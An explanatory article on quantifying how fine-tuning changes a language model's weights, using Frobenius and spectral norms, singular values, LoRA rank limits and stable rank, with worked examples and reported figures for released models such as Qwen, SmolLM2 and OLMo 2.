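# Measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model: Frobenius norm, spectral norm and stable rank of weight differences

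## What fine-tuning changes in a model's weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already been through a long, general training run. In the general run, a language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a smaller and more selective set of data, such as instructions with good answers.

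Most of the weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning leaves the shapes of these tables alone. Anyone who has both models can therefore subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

The weight difference, ΔW, records every change fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, but it may have sixteen million entries, too many to read directly. Researchers summarize it with norms, which measure its size, and with stable rank and related measures, which describe how many directions it uses. It is much less clear what researchers can infer from these numbers about the model's behaviour, what it has forgotten or the data it trained on.

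### The matrices of a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each token has a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, that runs through the whole stack. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

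A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on each of the others, its value matrix picks out the information to move, and its output matrix converts that information into something the layer can add to the residual stream. The feed-forward block (also called the MLP) then works on each token separately. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), a study of unusually large values in the residual stream, gives the usual modern form:

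FFN(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

Here x is the token's vector after rescaling. The gate and up matrices each expand x into a longer vector. SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry. The down matrix then returns the product to the width of the residual stream. One model in that study has 1.28 billion parameters, a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide and an inner vector of 8,192, so its gate, up and down matrices have about 16.8 million weights each.

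That makes seven matrices per layer, each with its own weight difference. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measures all 168 differences for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, and all 252 for the larger Qwen3-8B. Altaf leaves out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output head, which turns vectors into token probabilities.

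Since a weight matrix multiplies its input, (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx. For the same input, the fine-tuned matrix's output is the original output plus ΔWx, so it makes sense to study ΔW as a map in its own right. But fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so a later matrix receives different inputs than before, and the effect on the model's answers is not a simple sum over the separate ΔWs.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

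Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores are meant to reflect human preferences, developers usually first train a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then use that model's scores to train the language model (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a simple classification-style loss.

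Developers often run several kinds of fine-tuning in sequence. For OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, the developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Researchers can therefore compute a separate ΔW for each stage, using the previous checkpoint as the base.

All of these concern what the model trains on. A separate choice is which numbers the training may alter. Full fine-tuning alters all of them, which takes a lot of memory: 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, according to Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, brought this down to 350 gigabytes. It freezes the base matrix W, which has m rows and n columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns. The weight difference is then

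ΔW = (α/r) BA

where α is a constant that sets the scale. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so ΔW is zero when training begins. As Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, put it, full fine-tuning has mn trainable numbers per matrix and LoRA has mr + rn. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 and r = 8, that is 32,768 numbers in place of about 4.2 million.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. For a LoRA difference, the rank cannot exceed r, however the model is trained. Multiplying an input by A turns n numbers into r numbers, and multiplying by B then uses those r numbers to mix the r columns of B. Every output is therefore a mixture of the same r columns, so the outputs fill at most r dimensions. Under full fine-tuning, the rank is limited only by the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions.

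The developer largely determines both the rank of a LoRA difference and which matrices change before training starts. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and in most experiments only query and value. Adapting only those two leaves ΔW at exactly zero in the other five matrices of a modern layer. A developer can add BA into W after training and publish a single ordinary matrix, so these choices may not be visible from outside.

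### Taking a weight difference apart

Nearly every measurement of ΔW is based on the singular value decomposition, which exists for matrices of any shape. It gives a set of perpendicular input directions that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by some factor. The factors are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The directions are the unit-length singular vectors, v₁, v₂, … for the inputs and u₁, u₂, … for the outputs.

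A small example shows what this amounts to. Let ΔW have the rows (2.4, 2.2) and (0.8, 2.4). Multiplying it by the input v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.2, 2.4), which is 4 times the unit vector u₁ = (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying it by the perpendicular input v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) gives u₂ = (0.6, −0.8), with no stretching at all. The singular values are therefore 4 and 1, and the matrix splits into two pieces:

```
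( 2.4  2.2 )         ( 0.8 )                   (  0.6 )
( 0.8  2.4 )  =  4 × ( 0.6 ) ( 0.6  0.8 ) + 1 × ( -0.8 ) ( 0.8  -0.6 )

              =  ( 1.92  2.56 )  +  (  0.48  -0.36 )
                 ( 1.44  1.92 )     ( -0.64   0.48 )
```

Each piece has the form σuvᵀ, where uvᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of u with an entry of v. Every column of uvᵀ is a multiple of u, so the piece has rank one. A matrix is a sum of such pieces, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A LoRA difference with r = 8 on a matrix 2,048 wide has at most eight of these pieces, so the remaining 2,040 or more singular values are exactly zero before rounding.

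Keeping only the first k pieces gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original, as measured by the sum of squared errors over the entries. In the example, the first piece alone looks a good deal like ΔW. The norms and rank measures use only the singular values σ, so two differences with the same singular values get identical scores even if their directions are quite different.

### Who measures weight differences

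A published fine-tune normally comes with a statement of which base model it started from, and some people who download one check that statement by comparing the weights. Altaf computes the cosine between the two sets of weights, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. For seven official pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, it was 0.99 or more. But the OLMo 2 1B SFT checkpoint had a cosine of 0.00 with the main version of the released base model, across all 112 matrices. It had a cosine of 0.995 with a checkpoint from the end of a mid-training run, which was stored on a separate branch of the repository. Subtracting the main version would have given a ΔW that had nothing to do with fine-tuning. Altaf has not confirmed the reason for the mismatch with the maintainers.

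Other researchers want to explain forgetting, the loss of abilities that the base model had. Shuttleworth and colleagues compare the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training to find out why models trained with LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well on the new task but forget different amounts.

Weight differences also matter for storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted copies of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes as full models, but about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus a hundred small LoRA files. Similar savings are possible after full fine-tuning if a few rank-one pieces of ΔW produce most of its effect, since one can store those and drop the rest. People who merge models add weight differences from several fine-tunes to one base, and have to choose how large to make each difference.

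The most contested use concerns alignment training, the fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful and safe. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, this training mostly teaches a model which style to answer in and adds little to what it knows. If so, one might expect it to change the weights in a small, orderly way, and Altaf's paper is largely a reply to researchers who used rank measures to look for such a change. The method is also used outside language models. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) defines ΔW in the same way for image models of the Earth's surface, and examines how much the weights changed, in how many directions, and whether the main directions of the pretrained matrix survived.

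### Where the low-rank expectation came from

Many people who compute the rank of a ΔW expect it to be low. The expectation goes back to a puzzle that Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out to solve: why a few thousand examples are enough to tune hundreds of millions of weights. They borrowed a method from earlier work by Li and colleagues. Freeze the base weights θ₀, fix a random projection P that turns a short list of d numbers into a change to every weight in the model, and train only the short list z:

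θ = θ₀ + P(z)

The next step is to find the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, this was 207 on a task of recognising paraphrases with about 3,700 training examples, and 774 on a similar task with about 363,000 pairs of questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. These figures are for a version that uses some of the d numbers to set a scaling factor for each layer; without it, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 on the paraphrase task. The required d fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower for larger models.

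Inspired by this result, Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change to each weight matrix has a low "intrinsic rank". But Aghajanyan and colleagues counted trainable numbers for the whole model, not the rank of any matrix, and a low count does not imply a low rank. With d = 1, training can only scale one fixed random pattern up or down, yet the part of that pattern in each matrix will generally have full rank. Conversely, a single rank-one matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 takes 4,095 independent numbers to specify, many times the 207 that were enough for all of RoBERTa-Large.

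LoRA's success was the better evidence for the hypothesis. On GPT-3, with the query and value matrices adapted, r = 1 gave 73.4% accuracy on WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries, and r = 64 gave 73.5%. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the same ranks gave 91.3% and 91.4%. Full fine-tuning reached 73.8% on WikiSQL and 89.5% on MultiNLI. Adapting only the query matrix gave lower accuracy on WikiSQL, 68.8% for r = 1 and 70.5% for r = 4. Hu and colleagues also compared the directions learned with r = 8 and r = 64. They found that only the top directions overlapped much and suggested that the rest might be mostly noise from training.

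These experiments show that a low-rank change can be good enough for such tasks. They don't show what full fine-tuning does without a limit on rank, because every ΔW that Hu and colleagues examined had a limit set in advance. In a footnote, they warn against expecting a small r to work for every task, and give the example of a task in a language other than the one used for pretraining. Shuttleworth and colleagues note that later work found LoRA falling behind full fine-tuning on harder tasks such as writing code.

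For full fine-tuning, the expectation was wrong if taken literally, because Altaf reports that real updates are full rank in the strict sense. This finding is weaker than it sounds, since strict rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. For instance, the first piece of the example above, with rows (1.92, 2.56) and (1.44, 1.92), has rank one. Changing its last entry from 1.92 to 1.93 raises the rank to two, although the new singular value is only about 0.005, compared with about 4 for the other.

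## Frobenius and spectral norms as measures of size

Even a singular value of 0.005 raises a matrix's rank by one, so rank means little until one knows how large the weight difference is. Researchers mostly measure that size with two norms. The Frobenius norm combines the change in all directions, while the spectral norm measures only the change in the strongest direction, so two weight differences can have the same Frobenius norm but very different spectral norms.

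### Definitions and the inequality between them

The Frobenius norm treats a matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the length of that list:

‖ΔW‖_F = √(sum of all squared entries) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The two expressions agree because the singular vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so rewriting the matrix in terms of them only rotates it, which preserves the sum of squares. In the two-by-two example above, the squared entries are 5.76, 4.84, 0.64 and 5.76, which add up to 17. The singular values are 4 and 1, and their squares also add up to 17. The Frobenius norm is the square root of this sum, about 4.12.

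The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input:

‖ΔW‖₂ = the maximum of ‖ΔWx‖ / ‖x‖ over all nonzero x = σ₁

Here ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of the vector x. The spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of ΔWᵀΔW, which has no simple formula in terms of the entries of ΔW. It is at least the length of the longest row or column of ΔW. In the example, the spectral norm is 4 and this lower bound is about 3.26.

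If r is the rank of ΔW, the norms satisfy

‖ΔW‖₂ ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F ≤ √r ‖ΔW‖₂

The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm because σ₁² is one of the terms in the Frobenius sum. For a matrix of rank r, it is at most √r times the spectral norm because the sum has r nonzero terms and none exceeds σ₁². The Frobenius norm of a LoRA difference with r = 8 is therefore at most 2.83 times its spectral norm, while for a full-rank 2,048 by 2,048 matrix it can be up to about 45 times as large.

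### From norms to changes in output

Both norms describe how much ΔW changes the matrix's output. Suppose the coordinates of the input x are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Each coordinate of ΔWx is a row of ΔW multiplied by x. When one squares it and takes the average, the products of different coordinates of x cancel, each squared coordinate averages to one, and what remains is the sum of squares along the row. Adding up the rows gives

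average of ‖ΔWx‖² = ‖ΔW‖_F²

For any input whatever, with no assumption about how it is distributed,

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ ‖x‖

So the Frobenius norm gives a typical change for unstructured inputs, and the spectral norm gives a limit that no input can break.

Two 1,000 by 1,000 weight differences can both have Frobenius norm 10 but have different spectral norms. If the first has rank one, its only nonzero singular value is 10, so its spectral norm is also 10. If the second spreads the change evenly over 1,000 directions, its singular values all equal some s with 1,000 s² = 100, so its spectral norm is about 0.316.

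An input with independent unit-variance coordinates has a length of about √1,000, or 31.6. The even matrix changes the output by exactly 10 for any input of that length. The rank-one matrix also produces a root-mean-square change of 10, but the change varies widely between inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, the output changes by less than 1 for about 8% of them and by more than 20 for about 5%. For an input of the same length that lies exactly along the one active direction, the output changes by 316.

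*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which adding noise to a matrix affected its Frobenius and spectral norms differently. The paper's method, LIFT, trains only about 5% of the weights. It computes a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix and selects the positions where the approximation has its largest entries. The experiment compared random noise at these positions with noise at randomly chosen positions and at the positions of the largest original weights. In random matrices of several sizes, the Frobenius norm after adding noise was about the same for every choice of positions. The spectral norm barely changed with noise at random positions or at the largest weights, but rose clearly with noise at LIFT's positions, most of all in large matrices. In LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, noise at LIFT's positions also changed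 the spectral norm far more than noise elsewhere.

Noise of a given scale on a fixed number of entries has about the same Frobenius norm whichever entries are chosen, but its spectral norm depends on how they are arranged. A thousand changes of size s have a spectral norm of 31.6s if they all fall in one row, but only s if no two share a row or column. The largest entries of a low-rank matrix tend to cluster in a few rows and columns, which is probably why choosing LIFT's positions raised the spectral norm.

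Liu and colleagues also tested how such noise affects the model's behaviour. With noise at LIFT's positions, LLaMA-2-7B became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. As they added noise to more of these weights, the probability it gave to "Spain" after "Madrid is located in the country of" fell to zero. A version fine-tuned on mathematics lost all its accuracy on arithmetic problems. Noise at the other positions had little effect on these tests. Disturbances with similar Frobenius norms can therefore do very different amounts of damage. But this doesn't show that the spectral norm is the cause, since LIFT picks positions that matter to the base matrix's strongest directions, and noise there might be harmful whatever its spectral norm.

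Real inputs are also far from independent. If M is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs a matrix actually receives, the mean squared output change is the trace of ΔW M ΔWᵀ, which can be well above or below ‖ΔW‖_F². In many transformers, the vectors at an early position have a few very large coordinates, and attention heads place much of their attention weight on that position, which is called an attention sink.

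*Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the spectral norm to study changes that disturb the attention sink. It compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two related models, one trained further on text only and one that also takes images. In every late layer examined, the image model's query and key matrices were further from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's in spectral norm than the text-only model's were, with median ratios of 4.44 for query and 3.65 for key. The spectral norm makes sense here because the change in attention scores grows with the size of the input, and the inputs at the sink are unusually large. However, it gives only an upper limit on the effect of ΔW, and the sink's vectors come near that limit only if they point along ΔW's strongest input direction.

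### Relative change and how to average it

A Frobenius norm of 10 is a large change for a small matrix and a small one for a large matrix. The usual remedy is to divide by the same norm of the base matrix:

relative change = ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F

The relative Frobenius change, ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F, equals the root-mean-square change of a weight divided by the root-mean-square size of a weight, because ΔW and W have the same number of entries. The relative spectral change, ‖ΔW‖₂ / ‖W‖₂, can differ from it. In Altaf's instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top singular direction holds on average 4.2% of the energy (squared Frobenius norm) of ΔW, but only 2.2% of the energy of W. These averages imply that the relative spectral change is roughly 1.4 times the Frobenius one.

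A model has many matrices, and papers combine them differently. Suppose one matrix has a base norm of 100 and a change of 1, and another has a base norm of 10 and a change of 2. Their relative changes are 1% and 20%, so the mean of the ratios is 10.5%. Pooling all the weights first gives

√(1² + 2²) / √(100² + 10²) = 2.236 / 100.5 = 2.2%

The mean of ratios counts each matrix equally, whatever its size, while the pooled ratio counts each weight equally, so matrices with large norms dominate it. *Reuse or Relearn?* computes a ratio for each matrix and then averages over attention and feed-forward layers. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) pools all the parameters within a layer and uses the resulting ratio as a control, to check whether another measure of change merely tracks how far the weights moved.

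The measured change also depends on which parameters are included. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compares Qwen2.5-0.5B with its instruction-tuned version and gets an average relative change of 4.5%, while Altaf gets 7.8% for the same pair. Altaf's figure covers only the seven matrices of each layer, but Wang's average also includes layer norms, which are short lists of scaling factors. These may change very little, which would lower the average. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a study of a reinforcement-learning method, found little change in layer norms and much more in the attention and feed-forward matrices.

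Besides its seven matrices, a Qwen2.5 layer has two layer norms and three bias vectors. If the matrices were each at 7.8% and the other five items at zero, the average over all twelve would be about 4.5%. The choice of which items to average could therefore explain the whole gap if Wang's average includes the biases.

Relative change also depends on which weights a model uses to compute a given function, since different weights can compute the same one. If you double a scaling factor in a layer norm and halve the matching column in each matrix that takes its output as input, the model's output stays the same. Wang applied random rescalings of this kind, by factors between 0.5 and 2, to one layer in each of three models. A symmetric version of the relative change in the attention matrices rose by a factor of 7 to 23.

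Reordering the inner units of a feed-forward block has an even stronger effect. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it left the output unchanged up to rounding, but the cosine with the instruction-tuned weights fell from about 1 to 0.002. When two matrices have equal norm and a cosine of zero, their difference has √2 times that norm, a relative change of 141%. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder units, so comparing a model's weights directly with its parent's still makes sense, but the comparison would fail if someone reordered or rescaled the weights before publishing them.

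### Computing the norms

The Frobenius norm takes a single pass over the entries. For the spectral norm, one can avoid a full singular value decomposition by using power iteration. It starts with a random vector x and repeats two steps:

1. Multiply x by ΔW and then by ΔWᵀ.
2. Rescale the result to length one.

Each round multiplies the part of x along the i-th input direction by σᵢ², so the strongest direction soon dominates. The estimate of the spectral norm is then ‖ΔWx‖.

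In the earlier example, the start vector (1, 0) has components of 0.6 and 0.8 along the two input directions. After one round the components are 9.6 and 0.8, and the estimate is 3.987, compared with the true value of 4. The estimate can't exceed σ₁, because no input of length one stretches by more than that. The method needs more rounds to settle on a direction when the top two singular values are close together.

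LoRA differences allow a shortcut that never forms the product BA. A QR decomposition writes a thin matrix as Q times R, where the columns of Q are perpendicular with length one and R is only r by r. Doing this for both factors gives B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, and so

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The outer matrices preserve lengths on the relevant r dimensions, so BA has the same nonzero singular values as the r-by-r matrix between them, as *W2T* (2026) proves. The singular value decomposition of that small matrix gives both the Frobenius and spectral norms of BA.

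*A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) reports that decomposing a matrix of width d in thin form takes on the order of dr² operations, compared with d³ for a direct decomposition. For d = 2,048 and r = 8, that is about 131,000 versus 8.6 billion. Keeping the thin form also cuts the memory needed to analyse one set of LoRA matrices from several gibibytes to a few tens of mebibytes. The Frobenius norm alone requires no decomposition, because ‖BA‖_F² is the trace of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), a product of two r-by-r matrices.

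It is easy to leave out the factor α/r, which multiplies both norms. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) decomposes BA and keeps the scaling factor separate, so the singular values of BA must be multiplied by that factor to give those of ΔW. Another easy mistake is to measure A or B alone. At the start of training, A already has a sizeable norm although ΔW is zero. Later, multiplying B by ten and dividing A by ten changes the norm of each matrix but not ΔW.

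### What a small difference does to the singular values of W

Some researchers compare the singular values of the whole weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, instead of looking at ΔW. Weyl's inequality limits what they can find. For every i,

|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂

No singular value of W can change by more than the spectral norm of the difference ΔW. Suppose W has singular values of 50, 20 and 1, and ΔW has a spectral norm of 0.5. The largest singular value must end up between 49.5 and 50.5, a change of at most 1%, while the smallest can end up anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, a change of up to 50%. A small difference therefore changes the large singular values of W very little in proportion to their size, whatever the model learned.

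The inequality does not work in reverse, since a large ΔW can leave the singular values unchanged. If W stretches one axis by 2 and another by 1, and fine-tuning swaps the two factors, the singular values are still 2 and 1. But ΔW has a Frobenius norm of √2, which is 63% of the norm of W.

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (*Diffract*, 2026) found something close to this in real models. They studied continual pre-training, in which a developer resumes next-token training on a more specialised mixture of data. They mainly used OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained further on mathematics, instructions, code or general text. The singular values of the weight matrices barely changed. To test whether these small changes mattered, they took a model trained further on mathematics, kept its singular vectors, and restored the singular values from before that training. Its accuracy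 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, did not fall. The singular vectors therefore held what the model had learned, and a comparison of singular values would have missed it.

### How far released models move

Altaf measured relative changes for thirteen released pairs:

| Fine-tuned model | Compared with | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | base | 1.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | base | 6.2% |
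| SmolLM2-360M instruct | base | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | base | 7.8% |
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | base | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | base | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | base | 12.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B after SFT | mid-training checkpoint | 9.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B after DPO | SFT checkpoint | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B after reinforcement learning | DPO checkpoint | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | base | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | base | 92% |
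| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base | 156% |

For the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the relative change ranges from 1.2% to 12.7%. This is consistent with the cosines of 0.99 or more that Altaf found for the same pairs, since a relative change of 12.7% cannot bring the cosine below about 0.992. The changes in the code and mathematics specialists are about as large as the weights themselves, or larger. The change in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B exceeds the 141% expected if every matrix were replaced with an unrelated one of equal norm, so its weights have almost certainly grown as well as changed direction.

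The specialists trained on far more data than the instruction-tuned models. Wang's results show a similar split. The differences between base and instruction-tuned models in eight pairs range from 0.6% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B. For four code and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, all made by continued pretraining, Wang's table gives differences between 30% and 83%, though the text gives 47% as the upper end. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) transfers weight differences from ordinary language models to models that generate text by gradual denoising. It also reports much larger norms after continued pretraining than after post-training.

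Among instruction-tuned models, the size of the weight change does not follow the number of parameters in any simple way. Qwen2.5-1.5B moved by 1.2%, while the larger Qwen3-8B moved by 8.4%. Wang suggests that heavier reinforcement learning from human feedback explains the large changes in the Llama-3.2 models, but notes that architecture and data also differ. OLMo 2 gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Nearly all of its change came from SFT. The DPO and reinforcement-learning stages each moved the weights by less than half a percent, which is small enough that rounding could account for part of the measured difference. But this is only one developer's recipe, and another could train much longer or faster at the later stages.

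Language models are also not typical of fine-tuned models in general. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, full fine-tuning of satellite-image models changed attention weights by an average of 46% and feed-forward weights by 49%, across fifteen combinations of model and task. In one model, CROMA, both changed by more than 130% on a crop-classification task.

### Which parts of the model move

Some parts of a model can change much more than others, which an overall figure doesn't show. *Diffract* has the most detailed breakdown for continual pre-training. In the feed-forward blocks, the Frobenius norm of ΔW increased from earlier to later layers, whether the training data was mathematics, instructions or general text. The pattern was less regular in attention blocks. Each has several heads that work in parallel, with their own slices of the query, key, value and output matrices, and heads in the same layer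 changed by very different amounts. Some changed a lot on every kind of data, while others changed mainly on one.

These patterns depended on how much pretraining the model had received. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the growth towards later layers and the large differences between heads were clear after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. After only 20 billion tokens, changes were more even across heads.

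*Weight Patching* (2026) reports larger average changes in feed-forward blocks than in attention for released instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Any such comparison needs some correction for matrix size. If every weight changes by the same amount, the weight difference for a matrix with four times as many entries has twice the Frobenius norm.

Borodin and colleagues tested whether the heads that moved most are the ones that matter most for the new ability. They reset heads to their state before continual pre-training, a few at a time, and measured GSM8K accuracy along the way. With a good measure of importance, the accuracy curve should look very different depending on whether the resets start with the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked heads. They scored each measure by the area between these two curves, which is zero for a random order. As a reference,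 they ranked heads by how much accuracy fell when they reset each one alone.

| Way of ranking heads | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of resetting each head alone | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| Frobenius norm of the head's change | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Scaled norm after mathematics minus scaled norm after general text | 11.0 | 6.0 |

In the smaller model, the plain norm got only about a quarter of the reference score. Subtracting the same head's change from training on general text roughly doubled the score, probably because some heads change whenever training continues, whatever the data, and their large norms have little to do with mathematics. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the plain norm did about as well as the reference, and the subtracted version did better than both.

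Resetting up to 60% of the heads, chosen by the subtracted ranking, caused no significant loss of quality. In the 7-billion-parameter model, resetting about 15% even improved the mathematics score by up to 4%. Much of the size of these weight differences was therefore unnecessary for the ability the training was meant to add.

There was further redundancy within the matrices. Dropping the smallest half of ΔW's singular values in the 7-billion-parameter model, or the smallest 70% in the 13-billion-parameter model, caused no measurable loss on GSM8K. In the 1-billion-parameter model, however, dropping 30% lowered its accuracy by about a tenth.

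### Size and the amount of training

Altaf's own fine-tuning runs make it possible to separate the effect of the training data's content from the effect of the amount of training. Altaf trained every attention and feed-forward matrix in all of them, and used the same learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, for the runs on plain text and code. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, 680 steps on Python code gave a total Frobenius norm of 6.3, and about 1,820 steps on code gave 10.1. Repeating a run with a different random seed and data sample usually gave a norm within about 1% of the first.

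The content of the text made less difference. After about 1,900 steps, training on Wikipedia articles gave a norm of 12.1, and training on the same articles with their words scrambled gave 12.3. A model can learn little from the scrambled text beyond how often each word occurs, yet the weights moved about as far. On SmolLM2-360M, they moved further with the scrambled text (20.8) than with the original (17.4).

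The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, helps to explain this. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error on the current batch of examples. Altaf used a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). Leaving aside small corrections, each step changes the weight by

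learning rate × m / √v

If the gradient for a weight stays about the same from step to step, the ratio m/√v is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about one learning rate. Large and small gradients therefore produce steps of similar length, because dividing by √v removes most of the effect of the gradient's size.

This gives a rough ceiling on the norm. Altaf's instruction-tuning run on Qwen2.5-0.5B took 1,840 steps with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Its cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly to zero, makes the average about half the peak. The measured matrices contain 358 million weights. If every weight took full steps in one unchanging direction, then

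movement per weight = ½ × 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,840 = 0.0184

Frobenius norm = 0.0184 × √358,000,000 ≈ 350

The observed norm was 10.4, or 3% of this. The limit on a single step is approximate, because with common Adam settings one large gradient after a long run of near-zero ones can produce a step about three times the learning rate.

The gap means that most steps cancelled out. The opposite extreme is a weight whose gradients are pure noise, with no relation between one step and the next. Its squared movements then add up, as in a random walk, instead of the movements themselves. For a cosine schedule, the average squared learning rate is 3/8 of the squared peak, so the expected norm is

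peak learning rate × √(3/8 × steps × number of weights)

Comparing this calculation with Altaf's runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and assuming that DPO used the cosine schedule too, gives:

| Run | Peak learning rate | Steps | Norm for pure noise | Observed norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 680 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Code, longer | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,820 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,840 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
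| Wikipedia | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,910 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,920 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 570 | 1.38 | 1.37 |

The estimate uses no information about the data, yet it comes within 5% of the observed norm in four of the six runs and within about 20% in the other two. The models did learn from their data, so the gradients were not pure noise, but movement that was consistent from step to step seems to have added little to the total size. The estimate is less accurate for SmolLM2-360M. That model's SFT run also took 1,840 steps and reached a norm of 14.9, although the formula gives at most about 10 for a model of its size. Its gradients may have pointed in similar directions more often.

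Altaf also repeated the DPO run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the model from the normal run favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the model from the swapped run did so 51% of the time, no better than chance. Both weight differences had a norm of 1.37.

A larger relative change in a released model may therefore reflect a higher learning rate or more steps, and developers often don't publish either. Researchers who use norms to predict forgetting, or to classify how a model was trained, need to hold these settings fixed or correct for them. Differences in these settings can also distort comparisons between training methods. Liu and colleagues report that LIFT, which trains 5% of the weights, produces larger weight differences than full fine-tuning. But in their question-answering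 experiments, for example, they tried learning rates of up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ for LIFT and only up to 1 × 10⁻⁴ for full fine-tuning.

Even when the amount of training is equal, the norm can depend on the data. Borodin and colleagues trained their 1- and 7-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of each kind of data, and general text moved the weights less than mathematics or instructions did. The general text resembled what the models had already seen in pretraining, so a small norm might mean that there was little left to learn. But a large norm does not mean that there was much to learn, because Altaf's scrambled articles show that unfamiliar text can move the weights a long way even when it contains almost nothing to learn.

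## Stable rank and the other measures of rank

In the example above, two 1,000 by 1,000 weight differences had the same Frobenius norm, 10. One had a spectral norm of 10 and changed the weights in a single direction, while the other had a spectral norm of 0.316 and changed them in a thousand. Stable rank converts the ratio of the two norms into a number of directions. Researchers also count directions with at least four other measures, and the five can differ by a factor of 90 on the same matrix. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the disagreement over whether fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in a few directions or in nearly all of them.

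### Stable rank

The definition is

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The two-by-two matrix with singular values 4 and 1 has a stable rank of 17/16, or about 1.06. The two differences with Frobenius norm 10 have stable ranks of 1 and 1,000.

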